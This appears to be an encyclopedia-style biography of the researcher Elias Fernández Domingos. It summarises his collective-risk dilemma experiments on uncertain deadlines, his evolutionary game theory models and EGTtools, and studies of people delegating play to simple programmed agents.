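# Elias Fernández Domingos: collective-risk experiments, delegation to artificial agents and models of AI governance

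## His career, his collaborators and the game he studies

Elias Fernández Domingos is a Spanish-trained telecommunications engineer and a postdoctoral researcher in artificial intelligence at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). He studies how people cooperate when a group faces a shared danger, and what changes when software takes over some or all of the decisions. His best-known work is a series of laboratory experiments with the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must pay a target sum into a common account over several rounds, or its members risk losing the money they kept. He and his co-authors first used the game to study uncertain deadlines, and later to study delegation, in which a person chooses or programs an artificial agent to play the whole game for them. He has also joined a larger group of researchers who model trust between the users, developers and regulators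 of AI systems.

### Education and posts

Fernández Domingos graduated from the University of Vigo in 2015, having specialised in telematics (the engineering of computer networks) and electronics. According to *Elias Fernández Domingos*, his biography at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel's AI lab, he spent part of 2014–15 on an Erasmus internship at the AGH University in Krakow, where he worked on agent-based methods and evolutionary algorithms. Agent-based methods simulate a population as many separate decision-makers, each with its own rules. Evolutionary algorithms look for good solutions by copying and varying the best ones so far. He returned to both in his doctoral work.

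That work began in January 2017 with a four-year grant from FWO, the research council of Flanders. He received the degree of Doctor of Sciences on 17 December 2020. The VUB's notice, *PhD Elias Fernández Domingos* (2020), lists it as a joint PhD with the University of Vigo, supervised by Tom Lenaerts and Juan C. Burguillo and co-supervised by Jelena Grujić. atlanTTic, a telecommunications research centre in Vigo, also includes the thesis in its list, *teses doutorais*, with the same two main supervisors.

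Fernández Domingos also worked at the Université Libre de Bruxelles (ULB), the French-speaking counterpart of the VUB, although neither record of his degree includes it. *Coordinating Human and Agent Behavior in Collective-Risk Scenarios* (Fernández Domingos, Burguillo and colleagues, 2017) lists him at the AI lab of the VUB, the Machine Learning Group of the ULB and the department of telematic engineering in Vigo. He returned to Vigo for a research visit from February to May 2020.

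After the doctorate his main base seems to have moved across the city to the ULB. *EGTtools* (Fernández Domingos, Santos and Lenaerts, 2023) lists the ULB first among his affiliations and the VUB second, and gives a ULB address for correspondence. It credits his funding to the FWO doctoral grant and to two grants from F.R.S.-FNRS, which finances research at Belgium's French-speaking universities. One of these was a *Chargé de Recherche* grant, the fund's postdoctoral fellowship. The paper doesn't date the grants, so it is stronger evidence for a ULB post around 2022 and 2023 than for the whole period from 2021 to 2024. In the first years after the thesis, his research turned to delegation, with local electricity networks as a test case in which households would leave the trading and scheduling of their energy to adaptive software agents.

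Since October 2024, Flemish money has again funded his research. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) lists his FWO project, "A theory of delegation and hybrid interactions with artificial intelligent systems", as running until September 2027. "Hybrid" refers to groups in which people play alongside artificial agents. The Brussels Institute for Advanced Studies (BrIAS) made him a junior fellow for 2025, and its page *Elias Fernández Domingos* lists him as an FWO senior postdoctoral researcher at the VUB.

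### A project about people and machines from the start

The subject of the current grant overlaps with that of Fernández Domingos's 2017 doctoral project, which already had "human and agent behavior" in its title. The project outline, which he wrote with colleagues, covered climate negotiations and, within a page, peer-to-peer energy markets and shared computing resources, where software may have to make the same kind of choice as people.

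They proposed that people's behaviour under a collective risk depends heavily on how well they foresee future outcomes and the effects of their own actions. Their first evidence came from a simulated gift-giving game. In each round a "dictator" meets a "receiver", who looks at the dictator's reputation and decides whether to play. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. Otherwise, the dictator decides how much of a sum of money to share, and that amount becomes part of the reputation the next receiver sees. The researchers simulated the players with recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory of earlier inputs. Some agents only reacted to the past, while others used the network to predict what would happen next. Only the predicting agents adjusted when the context of the game changed, as human players had done in an earlier experiment.

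This was limited evidence for a claim about climate-style dilemmas, since the game had two players at a time and no shared danger. The team planned to extend the result to the collective-risk dilemma. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020), which reports the best-known experiment of the doctorate, models how people respond to an uncertain deadline. Its model uses simple rules based on the previous round and does not include prediction.

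In March 2019 he spoke on "Climate Change, Uncertainty and the Collective-Risk Dilemma", and in June he took part in an event on how AI could help people cooperate to avoid the consequences of climate change.

Apart from his thesis, he has published little under his name alone: two pieces of software from 2020 (the first release of EGTtools and a web platform for running behavioural experiments) and some teaching slides. In the slides for a 2024 summer-school course, *Multi-Agent Systems and Evolution*, Fernández Domingos (2024) asks students to change perspective "from individual to population", because much of the complexity comes from many individuals interacting. That is a view about method, and some of the slides are by Lenaerts. His opinions on policy, and on whether people ought to delegate, appear mainly in joint papers and are as much his co-authors' as his own.

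### The people he works with

Lenaerts co-authored all the experiments described in the later sections. According to the Université Libre de Bruxelles' *Tom Lenaerts*, he is a professor at the ULB and heads its Machine Learning Group with Gianluca Bontempi. He also has research affiliations with the VUB's AI lab and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and his interests range from human behaviour in social dilemmas to the genetics of disease. His ties to both Brussels universities probably explain how Fernández Domingos came to be affiliated with both. FARI, a joint AI institute of the two universities, lists Ann Nowé as head of the VUB's AI lab. She co-authored the 2017 outline and is the administrative supervisor of the current FWO project. Grujić, the thesis co-supervisor at the VUB, worked on both the deadline experiment and the first delegation experiment.

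Burguillo supervised the Spanish half of the doctorate from the department of telematic engineering at the Universidade de Vigo and took part in the early work on anticipation. The university's *Publications by the researcher in collaboration with Elias Fernández Domingos* lists seven entries from 2017 to 2022, including a 2017 article on how cooperation emerges in groups whose network of contacts keeps changing.

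Francisco C. Santos, of the Instituto Superior Técnico and the research institute INESC-ID in Lisbon, contributes expertise in evolutionary models. He and Lenaerts worked together long before Fernández Domingos joined them. According to the Instituto Superior Técnico, Google selected a paper they wrote with Jorge Pacheco, on social dilemmas in structured populations, as one of ten 2006 classics in game theory and decision science. Santos and Lenaerts jointly supervised the work on EGTtools.

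Inês Terrucha, of Ghent University–IMEC and the VUB, co-authored *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) and then led the follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025). In the follow-up, she, Fernández Domingos and colleagues let people reprogram their agents for a second game.

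The Anh Han, of Teesside University in Middlesbrough, co-authored the governance models as part of a team of a dozen or more people that does not include Lenaerts. Han's own group has since returned to the collective-risk dilemma, with language models as the players.

### The collective-risk dilemma

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 as a laboratory version of the climate problem. Six people received 40 euros each. In each of ten rounds, every player put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account after learning what the others had given in the previous round. If the account reached 120 euros, the players kept whatever they had not given, and the experimenters spent the 120 euros on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group fell short, a random draw decided whether everyone lost their remaining money. The risk of that loss was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending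 on the group.

Most groups failed to reach the target. Even when the risk was 90%, only about half of the original groups reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated that version as a baseline. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) add in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* that contributions rose when the risk was high, but that most groups missed the target by a small margin.

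The Brussels experiments with six players keep Milinski's numbers and fix the risk at 90%, but they drop the climate story and show players experimental money units and a common account. Fernández Domingos and colleagues explained in 2020 that this keeps participants' awareness of climate change from influencing the results and lets the conclusions apply to other shared dangers, such as epidemics. The drawback is that the experiments can show how people handle the incentives of the climate problem but can't measure how strongly they feel about the climate itself.

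If all six players give 2 units in every round, each has given 20 by the end, the account holds exactly 120, and each keeps 20. If one player gives nothing and the other five cover the target by giving 24 each, the five keep 16 each and the free rider keeps 40. If nobody gives anything, each player has a 10% chance of keeping 40 units, which is worth 4 units on average. A group that narrowly misses the target does even worse, because with 118 units collected, each player has about 20 left, and the 90% risk of losing them reduces their expected value to about 2.

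Free riding in this game is therefore both tempting and dangerous. Suppose five players have each given 20 units, for a total of 100. If the sixth player tries to keep all 40 of their units, the group misses the target and that player can expect to end up with 4, whereas contributing 20 would have left them with 20.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, the study from Han's group, worked out the general case. They looked for Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no player can gain by changing their own contribution alone. For any risk below certainty, an outcome is an equilibrium only if it fits one of two descriptions:

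- Nobody gives anything. One player acting alone can give at most 40 units, far short of 120, so a lone contribution is wasted.
- The account ends at exactly 120, and no player's total exceeds the risk multiplied by the endowment (the money each player holds at the start). This can happen only when the risk is at least one half, because at any lower risk six totals under that ceiling add up to less than 120.

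With a 90% risk and an endowment of 40, that ceiling is 36 units. A player who has to give 36 keeps 4, the same amount they could expect if they let the group fail. Very unequal divisions of the burden can therefore be stable, and the rules don't specify which division the players should choose.

Whether the target is worth reaching depends on the level of risk. Members of a group that gives nothing can expect to keep 36 units each at a 10% risk, 20 at 50% and 4 at 90%, while members of a group that reaches the target exactly keep 20 each on average. Players who care only about their average earnings should therefore gamble when the risk is below 50%, so some of Milinski's failed groups at 10% may simply have made a good bet. At 90%, success is clearly better for everyone, so, as Terrucha and colleagues point out, the problem reduces to coordinating who contributes and when.

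Even then, unequal giving remains a source of friction. All six players share the same account and the same random draw, so a player who gives less than another can expect to end up with more. This is true whether the group succeeds or fails, unless failure makes the loss certain.

### Evolutionary game theory in plain words

Fernández Domingos and his co-authors use evolutionary game theory to explain what players do in such a game. Evolutionary game theory is the study of how strategies spread in a population when players are more likely to copy those that earn more. It began in biology, and *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* traces its success to "The logic of animal conflict", which John Maynard Smith and George Price published in *Nature* in 1973.

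Classical game theory assumes that players work out their best move and expect everyone else to do the same. Fernández Domingos and colleagues argue that this is too demanding for people in many real situations, especially when the population is large. In evolutionary game theory, each member of a population instead follows a simple habit, such as "give 2 units every round", and earns whatever that habit brings in the groups they end up in. From time to time, one member compares their earnings with another's and may copy that member's habit. They are more likely to copy it the more the other has earned. Occasionally, a member tries a habit at random. The researcher runs this process for a long time and records which habits are common.

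The standard teaching example has two habits, Hawk and Dove. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2 points and the Dove gets nothing. Two Hawks fight and lose half a point each, and two Doves get nothing. A lone Hawk among Doves does very well, so others copy it. But a lone Dove among Hawks also does better than its neighbours, because it gets zero while they lose half a point, so Doves spread too. The population settles at four Hawks in every five, without anyone having to plan this or understand the game.

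The same pressures apply in the collective-risk dilemma. A free rider in a successful group earns more than the others and attracts imitators. As free riders multiply, more groups miss the target, and free riding stops being profitable. Chance also matters, because a good habit can die out through bad luck in a small population. Fernández Domingos and colleagues note that real collective efforts, including climate summits, often involve few enough participants for this to matter.

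A model of this kind can show that imitation would be enough to produce the behaviour seen in the laboratory, but not that people learned that way. Fernández Domingos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that theirs was one of many possible approaches. They also warned in 2023 that large simulations "can easily become black boxes". EGTtools, which Fernández Domingos wrote and which is free to use, partly addresses this problem. It runs both simulations and exact calculations, so researchers can check one against the other when the problem is small enough. Huynh and colleagues used it in 2026 to calculate which language models would take over a population in which agents copy the higher earners.

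## Experiments on climate-style dilemmas with an uncertain deadline

In Milinski's version of the collective-risk dilemma, players know they have ten rounds to collect 120 units. Governments negotiating over emissions don't have such a clear deadline. Cooperation fell in earlier experiments where the size of the target was uncertain. In their 2020 experiment, Fernández Domingos and colleagues kept the target fixed and made the deadline uncertain.

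They put 246 people into 41 groups of six. The endowment, the allowed contributions and the 90% risk were the same for everyone, but the length of the game varied:

- **Known end (12 groups):** the game lasted exactly ten rounds.
- **Low uncertainty (14 groups):** the game lasted at least eight rounds. After round 8 and every later round, the computer rolled a virtual six-sided die and ended the game on a 1 or a 2, a chance of one in three.
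- **High uncertainty (15 groups):** the game lasted at least six rounds. From then on the computer rolled a ten-sided die and again stopped on a 1 or a 2, a chance of one in five.

In every version, the researchers told players that the expected length of the game was ten rounds. Players had to answer questions about the rules correctly before starting. They saw what each group member had given in the previous round, but not the running total, which they had to estimate.

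The game's average length of ten rounds is a poor guide to how fast a group should give. A group that gives 12 units a round reaches 120 only in round 10. Under low uncertainty, the game must continue past two rolls of the die to get there, which happens with probability (2/3)², or about 44%. Under high uncertainty, it must continue past four rolls, with probability (4/5)⁴, or about 41%. To be certain of success, the group would have to average 15 units a round under low uncertainty and 20 under high uncertainty, out of a possible 24. Giving faster doesn't increase the total the group must contribute, but an individual who gives 4 units early risks finding that the others don't follow.

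### What the players did

In their preprint, Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe their methods at length and give the counts behind the main results. The fair share is 20 units, half the endowment.

| | Known end | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the target | 8 of 12 (67%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Players in successful groups who gave less than 20 | 9 (19%) | 13 (24%) | 13 (31%) |
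| Exactly 20 | 21 (44%) | 17 (31%) | 8 (19%) |
| More than 20 | 18 (38%) | 24 (44%) | 21 (50%) |
| Correlation with others' previous giving, successful groups | −0.08 (p = 0.11) | 0.28 (p < 0.001) | 0.27 (p < 0.001) |
| The same correlation, failed groups | −0.12 (p = 0.09) | 0.02 (p = 0.78) | 0.09 (p = 0.11) |

The differences in success were not statistically significant in the researchers' test (p = 0.50). If uncertainty had no effect, differences at least this large would appear about half the time. But with so few groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Luck with the dice may also have affected the results. Only 4 of the 15 high-uncertainty groups were still playing in round 9, compared with an expected seven to eight. Their games lasted about 8.5 rounds on average, so these groups had less time than the design intended.

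The change in timing is clearer. With a known end, groups gave about 12 units a round, and the successful ones reached the target only in the last round. The failed groups came close, but lowered their contributions in the last two rounds, while the successful ones raised theirs. Under uncertainty, both successful and failed groups gave more in the first five rounds. In successful groups, more players gave over half a fair share in the opening rounds than in the rest of the game, a difference the researchers call significant. These groups reached the target around round 8 on average in both uncertain versions. That was just in time for the first roll of the die under low uncertainty, but two rounds after the game could first have ended under high uncertainty, so many of the successful groups had also risked the game ending before they reached the target.

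The burden also became less equal, although the evidence for this is weaker. A chi-square test on the nine counts in the table gives a p-value of about 0.17, so the overall shift could be chance. The drop in exact fair shares, from 44% with a known end to 19% under high uncertainty, is more convincing, with a p-value of about 0.01. Both tests assume that players are independent, but members of the same group influence each other.

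Fernández Domingos and his co-authors emphasize reciprocity most. In successful groups under uncertainty, players gave more when the other five had given more in the previous round, much like the strategy Tit-for-Tat in two-player games. The correlations are highly statistically significant but modest. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in players' choices. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to reciprocate, so the experiment can't establish that reciprocity caused the success.

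A shared time trend could also produce such a correlation. If everyone gives a lot early and less later, players' contributions will rise and fall together even if nobody is responding to anyone else. The preprint partly addresses this with a regression that controls for the half of the game, the balance of the common account and the player's remaining money. The others' previous contributions still predicted a player's choice under low uncertainty (p = 0.004) and high uncertainty (p = 0.008). But dividing the game into two halves accounts for time only coarsely. The researchers have published their data, so others could check whether the pattern survives when they compare players within the same round.

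### A model in which players copy each other

To explain these patterns, the researchers built an evolutionary model with five strategies. They chose the strategies after looking at how people had played:

- **Always-0** gives nothing.
- **Always-2** gives 2 units every round.
- **Always-4** gives 4 units every round.
- **Compensatory** starts with 2. After that it gives 0 if the other five gave more than 10 units between them in the previous round, and 4 otherwise.
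- **Reciprocal** also starts with 2. After that it gives 4 if the other five gave at least 10 units between them, and 0 otherwise.

All five stop giving once the group has reached the target. Six reciprocal players together give 12 units in the first round and 24 in each later one, so they pass the target of 120 in round 6, the earliest round in which the high-uncertainty game can end. Six compensatory players each alternate between giving 4 units and nothing, and pass the target only in round 10.

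The model has a population of 50 players, who meet in random groups of six. When player A compares earnings with player B, A copies B's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(β(f_A − f_B)))

Here f_A and f_B are the two players' average earnings, and β sets how much earnings matter. If β is zero, A copies B half the time whatever they earn. If β is very large, A almost always copies a higher earner and almost never a lower one. The published paper uses β = 0.004 (the preprint used 0.003), so earnings have only a weak effect on each decision to copy. If A earns 4 units and B earns 20, A copies B with a probability of about 51.6%, a slight bias that matters only because the population makes a great many comparisons.

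The researchers assume that players try a random strategy so rarely that each new strategy either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next one appears. The population is then almost always uniform, so the model only tracks moves between five states. A new strategy with no advantage takes over with probability 1/50, so a strategy counts as favoured if its probability of taking over is higher than that. The researchers use these probabilities to calculate how much of the time each strategy prevails.

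With a known end, no newcomer has an advantage against a population of always-0 or of always-2 players, so both are stable. High uncertainty removes that stability. Always-2 is now too slow, and always-0 and compensatory players can both displace it. The other strategies chase each other in a cycle like rock-paper-scissors:

1. Reciprocal players can invade always-0. Among free riders they give 2 units once and then stop, so they lose very little, and when six of them happen to meet they reach the target.
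2. Compensatory players can invade reciprocal ones. A compensatory player among five reciprocal players gives 6 units in the first two rounds and then leaves the rest to the others.
3. Always-0 can invade compensatory players, who give more to make up for what the free rider withholds.

Reciprocal players therefore become more common under uncertainty without taking over permanently, and contributions become more unequal. Both results match the direction of the laboratory findings, but the researchers drew the strategies from the same data, so this agreement is a weaker test than predicting the results of a new experiment would be.

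The model's finding that uncertainty barely changes group success is less secure. The preprint's calculation counts a population of always-2 players as successful in every version of the game. This looks like a mistake, because those players need ten rounds to succeed, and with the dice rolls they would do so only 44% or 41% of the time.

### Learning by trial and error

*Modeling behavioral experiments on uncertainty and cooperation with population-based reinforcement learning* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2021) describes a second model, in which agents learn from their own experience instead of by copying. Each of 50 simulated agents had a value for every possible contribution in every round. In each of 10,000 learning steps, the agents played in 1,000 random groups, then moved the value of each choice they had made 9% of the way towards what it had earned them. Choices with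 higher values became more likely in later games. The researchers also mixed agents from ten separately trained populations to check that the agents had not merely adapted to familiar partners.

This allowed them to compare uncertainty about whether failure leads to a loss, about the size of the target and about the deadline in a single model. When the risk of loss was below 50%, agents gave too little for any group to succeed. Above about 70%, nearly all groups succeeded if nothing else was uncertain, whereas only half to two-thirds of human groups succeed at a 90% risk. When either the target or the deadline was uncertain, fewer groups succeeded and fewer agents gave exactly the fair share. This model and the copying model therefore predict different effects of an uncertain deadline on success, and the laboratory data are too limited to decide between them.

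The researchers also sorted the successful agents into six clusters by behaviour. Agents trained with an uncertain deadline dominated two clusters, in which contributions rose and fell with those of the other players. Fernández Domingos and colleagues call this behaviour reciprocal and take it as agreement with the experiment. But the agents' choices depend only on the round number, and they have no information about what the others gave. The pattern must come from shared timing, since agents in both clusters give more in the first part of the game. The human players could see each other's contributions and may well have responded to them, but the simulation shows that apparent reciprocity can arise without any response. This makes the time-trend objection to the human data harder to dismiss.

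The researchers use the model's training to represent the habits that participants bring to the laboratory, not to show how people learn during an experiment.

### EGTtools

The copying model ran on an early version of EGTtools, Fernández Domingos's software library. Researchers supply a game, a set of strategies and a population size, and the library calculates which strategies spread.

For very large populations it uses the replicator equation, which leaves out chance. A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to that share multiplied by the difference between its earnings and the population average. For small populations it uses the copying rule described above. It can calculate the probability that a single newcomer takes over and the fraction of time the population spends in each state, and draw a diagram of which strategies invade which.

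The exact calculation quickly becomes unwieldy. Fifty players can be divided among five strategies in 316,251 ways, so the 2020 model used a shortcut and considered only the five populations in which everyone uses the same strategy. When this shortcut is unsuitable, EGTtools estimates the answer from many simulated runs. Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested these estimates on the Hawk–Dove game with 100 players, and they were almost identical to the exact results. The 2023 version assumed that any player could meet any other, so it couldn't represent players who deal only with their neighbours in a network. Outside the study of human cooperation, *An evolutionary model of rhythmic accelerando in animal vocal signalling* uses the library to examine how calls that speed up could evolve.

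### From student groups to climate policy

The participants were mostly students at the two Brussels universities, with an average age of 24. Each unit was worth 0.75 euros, so a player started with the equivalent of 30 euros. Those who gave a fair share in a successful group took home 15 euros, plus 2.50 for turning up. Fernández Domingos and colleagues list the narrow pool of participants as a limitation and suggest recruiting more widely in future experiments. They also want models that represent players' choices round by round, but think these might need more detailed data.

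How much the players knew may limit the experiments' relevance to climate negotiations more than the small stakes or the players' youth. They knew the exact odds, the exact target and the minimum number of rounds, none of which a climate negotiator can know. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* argues that experiments with dice study how people handle stated risks, whereas real shocks can come as a surprise. *Cooperative climate action under background risk* adds that wars, pandemics and other dangers affect real decisions at the same time, so studying one risk in isolation may mislead.

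The Brussels players also started with equal money and couldn't talk to each other. Countries differ greatly in wealth, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that poorer players contributed disproportionately in this kind of game. Negotiators also make promises, as did the 240 players in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, who proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions before rounds 1 and 6. In their 2021 survey of earlier experiments, Fernández Domingos and his co-authors found that communication eased or removed the coordination problem. Groups in Brussels may therefore have failed in ways that negotiators could avoid.

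The tendency to act earlier when time might run out is the finding most likely to carry over beyond the experiments, because the incentive comes from the structure of the problem rather than the sums involved. The success rates are specific to these groups and these dice. In 2020 the researchers wrote only that the trends "may hold potential lessons" for governance, and that the implications would vary from problem to problem. But they warned that uncertainty about how urgently the world must cut emissions could deepen polarisation.

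In 2021 they also recommended that policymakers keep the cost of cooperation low when the risk is moderate, and consider offering more contribution levels. This advice rests only on the learning model, because their experiment used a 90% risk and the same three contribution levels throughout.

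## What happens when people let artificial agents play for them

Players in the deadline experiments could change their strategy in every round. In 2022, Fernández Domingos and a larger team used the same six-player game with ten rounds and a 90% risk, but most participants could only choose, before the game began, which artificial agent would play for them.

### Choosing or programming an agent

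*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes three new versions of the game. In the first, participants chose one of five ready-made agents, each following one of the five strategies from the 2020 model. Each agent had a letter instead of a name, so that its label wouldn't suggest whether it was fair or generous.

In the second version, participants programmed an agent through five settings: its opening contribution, a threshold between 0 and 20 units, and what it would give when the other five players' total in the previous round was above, equal to or below that threshold. In the third, three people played in person alongside three agents. The researchers compared all three versions with the known-end groups from the 2020 experiment.

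| | People | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 72 | 12 | 8 (66.7%) |
| Chose a ready-made agent | 90 | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Programmed an agent | 48 | 8 | 7 (87.5%) |
| Three people, three agents | 48 | 16 | 11 (68.8%) |

These rows add up to 258 people, 186 of them in the new versions, but the article gives totals of 246 and 174. The whole 2020 experiment had 246 people and its two uncertain versions had 174, so the researchers probably carried those numbers over by mistake.

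Groups that delegated succeeded more often, but the evidence for an effect is weak. The article's main text compares the success rates without a significance test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.22 when comparing the 13 of 15 delegating groups that succeeded with the 8 of 12 groups that succeeded when people played for themselves. Combining the two delegation versions (20 of 23 groups) lowers the p-value to about 0.16. An experiment would need roughly 70 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The researchers also took their comparison group from an earlier experiment instead of randomly assigning people to play or delegate.

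They acknowledge some of this. The pandemic stopped them from running more sessions of the second and third versions, and they write that the data "hints towards interesting phenomena". The study's preprint, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), also lists the small sample, the student participants and the single, high level of risk as limitations.

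Among the ready-made agents, people most often chose the one that always gives 2 units and the compensatory one. Compared with the 2020 model's predictions, fewer people chose the agent that gives nothing, and more chose the reciprocal agent or the one that always gives 4. The researchers call this a bias towards agents that help the group, and most participants said they had wanted to maximise the group's chance of success. But these choices were compared with a model's predictions, not with the behaviour of people playing in person, so they can't establish that delegating made anyone more generous. Among the programmed agents, 41% were compensatory, 31% always gave 2, 10% were reciprocal and 8% gave nothing.

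In all three new versions, payoffs varied more between participants than in the people-only groups. Most people who delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had programmed an agent were more willing to delegate again.

### Why an agent might help

Fernández Domingos and his co-authors suggest that the agent works as a commitment device, an arrangement that binds a person to a plan. Someone who intends to give 2 units a round may be tempted to stop once the others seem likely to cover the rest, or may stop in anger when another player gives nothing. An agent keeps following its rule, which its owner can't change during the game.

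Knowing this may also affect which plan people choose. People who fear that others will let them down tend to hold back, which is known as betrayal aversion. The researchers suggest that delegation weakens this fear and makes people think about the final result instead of reacting to each round.

The experiment didn't measure fear or temptation, so this explanation remains untested. An agent also commits its owner to a rule that may allow them to stop giving. The reciprocal agent stops when the others give too little, just as a disappointed player might. The benefit may also come from deciding in advance, whether or not a machine carries out the decision. The 2022 article cites an experiment by de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent, with the same result when they stated beforehand what they would do in every possible situation.

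### One mistake or many

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues built a model of this difference in timing in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024). Players intend to follow one of the five strategies but make mistakes with probability ε. Someone who plays in person can make a mistake in any of the ten rounds. Someone who programs an agent can get any of four settings wrong: its opening contribution and its responses when the others give 0, 2 or 4 units on average. Someone who selects a ready-made agent can make only one mistake, which is to select the wrong agent. Once the game starts, the agent follows its rule without error.

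If ε is 5%, a person who plays all ten rounds has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of making at least one mistake. A person who configures an agent has about a 19% chance of getting at least one setting wrong, and a person who selects an agent has a 5% chance of selecting the wrong one. But a mistake made before the game can do more damage, because the agent may repeat it in every round.

The strategies then spread by copying, as in the 2020 model. Nearly every group succeeds when nobody makes mistakes. Mistakes of any kind lower the success rate, partly because they let players who give nothing become more common. At low error rates, this happens fastest when people play in person. Programming an agent therefore leads to more success than playing in person until ε reaches about 0.16, and selecting a ready-made agent does so until about 0.45.

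The researchers also let players choose whether to delegate. They predicted that, in the long run, most would do so if ε was below about 0.09 for programming an agent or 0.38 for selecting one. Most players would therefore delegate over a wider range of ε with ready-made agents, whereas the 2022 participants were more willing to delegate again if they had programmed their own.

All these thresholds depend on the assumption that a slip in a single round is exactly as likely as choosing the wrong agent. Terrucha and colleagues say they chose this assumption because it was the simplest and no experimental evidence supported a more specific one. Their model also leaves out people who notice a slip and make up for it in the next round. This omission favours delegation, since the ability to correct course is the main advantage of playing in person.

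The researchers connect the model to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In their model, misalignment is the gap between the strategy a person wants and the one their agent carries out. This is a narrow part of the problem, because the agents are simple and obedient and the user is always at fault. The model doesn't cover an AI system that misreads a clear instruction or learns an unwanted goal in training.

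### People and agents in the same group

The hybrid groups in the 2022 experiment succeeded about as often as groups of people alone. The researchers had hoped for a higher success rate, since they had taken the agents from successful groups in the programming version and expected them to encourage people to give. The participants knew their group included agents, but not which players were agents.

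After the game, 12 of the 15 people in failed groups thought the humans had given more than the agents, though the agents had given 0.33% more. In successful groups, 16 of 33 people thought the same, though there the agents had given 8.48% more. Only 28 of the 48 people held this belief overall, and it was most common in the groups where agents and humans had given almost the same. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that most participants wrongly saw agents as more selfish.

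In *The art of compensation*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) modelled how people might adapt to such agents over time. They simplified the game to one round in which each of six players gives either a tenth of their endowment or nothing. At least three must give, or the group risks losing everything. Some players are agents that give with a fixed probability. The others represent people and tend to copy whoever earns more.

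When the risk is high, the simulated people compensate for the agents, giving when the agents rarely give and stopping when the agents usually do. In groups of three people and three agents, more groups fail when the agents give at rates between these two, because the people have already stopped giving but the agents aren't yet reliable enough to secure the target. In groups of two people and four agents, the people give nothing and success depends entirely on the agents.

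This last result follows from the model's equations, in which either all the agents in a group give or none do. Two people playing with four agents can therefore never affect the outcome, because the group already has enough contributors if the agents give, and two people are too few if they don't. Giving would have been pointless for the simulated people, whereas Terrucha and colleagues suggest that they relaxed too much. If each agent decided separately, one or two would sometimes give, and the people could make up the difference.

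Cooperative agents can also encourage people to give. The preprint of the same paper, *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022), varied the number of contributors a group needed. When five of the six players had to give, adding many highly cooperative agents made the simulated people more willing to contribute, because the agents made a difficult target achievable.

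Whether a hybrid group counts as an improvement depends on what it replaces. The 2022 experiment compared hybrid groups with groups of six people, so the agents in effect took three people's places. Agents can also be added to an existing group. In the model, replacing people with agents and adding agents both raise success when the risk is low. When the risk is high, adding cooperative agents to a group that could reach the target by itself leaves its success rate unchanged or lowers it. If a group is too small to succeed alone, adding agents that sometimes give always helps.

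### A larger experiment with a surprise second game

In their 2025 experiment, Terrucha and colleagues recruited 460 people online and put them into 115 groups of four. Each player had 40 coins, the target was 80 and the risk was 50%. Some groups could give 0, 2 or 4 coins in each round, while others could also give 1 or 3. In each version, some groups played the game themselves and others programmed agents to play for them.

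These agents were more complex than those of 2022. Participants set an opening contribution and a response to each possible average contribution by the others. They also chose an amount in the common account at which the agent would switch to a second set of responses. Each agent therefore had eight settings in games with three options and twelve in games with five. After the game, the researchers announced that the same group would play again. Before the second game, participants saw how everyone had done, and those who had delegated could inspect the other agents and reprogram their own.

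With three options, groups that delegated gave significantly more in both games (one-sided p = 0.006 and p = 0.024), but their success rates didn't differ significantly from those of groups playing in person. The published totals imply that in the first game, 17 of 22 groups playing in person succeeded, as did roughly 20 of 27 delegating groups. With five options, delegation didn't significantly change the total given, but about half of the delegating groups reached the target, compared with 91% of those playing in person (p = 0.001 in both games).

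Terrucha and colleagues explain this by distinguishing accuracy from precision. Results are accurate if their average is close to the target, here 80 coins, and precise if they lie close together. With three options, delegating groups collected an average of 91.78 coins in the first game and 79.85 in the second, so they became very accurate. But they were not precise, because some groups collected far too much and others too little. People playing in person could watch the total and adjust their last few contributions, which kept most groups close to 80.

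Narrowly missing the target of 80 coins roughly halves what players can expect to keep, and every coin contributed beyond the target is wasted.

The second game tested whether agents protect people from feelings of betrayal. Among groups that played in person, those that had failed the first game gave less in the second than those that had succeeded (p = 0.03). Delegating groups showed no such difference. People who had delegated in a failed group raised their contributions much more than those from successful groups (p well below 0.001). Terrucha and colleagues take this as evidence that delegation helps people stay focused on the target after a failure.

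Chance could produce part of this pattern through regression to the mean. A group failed if it gave too little in the first game. If people program agents imprecisely, many failed groups would give more the second time even if nobody had learned anything, and many groups that had given more than they needed to would give less. This effect should be weaker among people playing in person, whose totals varied less. Only seven of the in-person groups had failed, so the evidence that failure discouraged them is also weak.

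The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

- **Risk:** At 50%, unlike at 90%, giving nothing pays as well on average as reaching the target, so some groups may have chosen to gamble.
- **Group size:** Terrucha and colleagues suggest that agents may help more in groups of six, because they respond to the group as a whole, while people may try to follow five other players.
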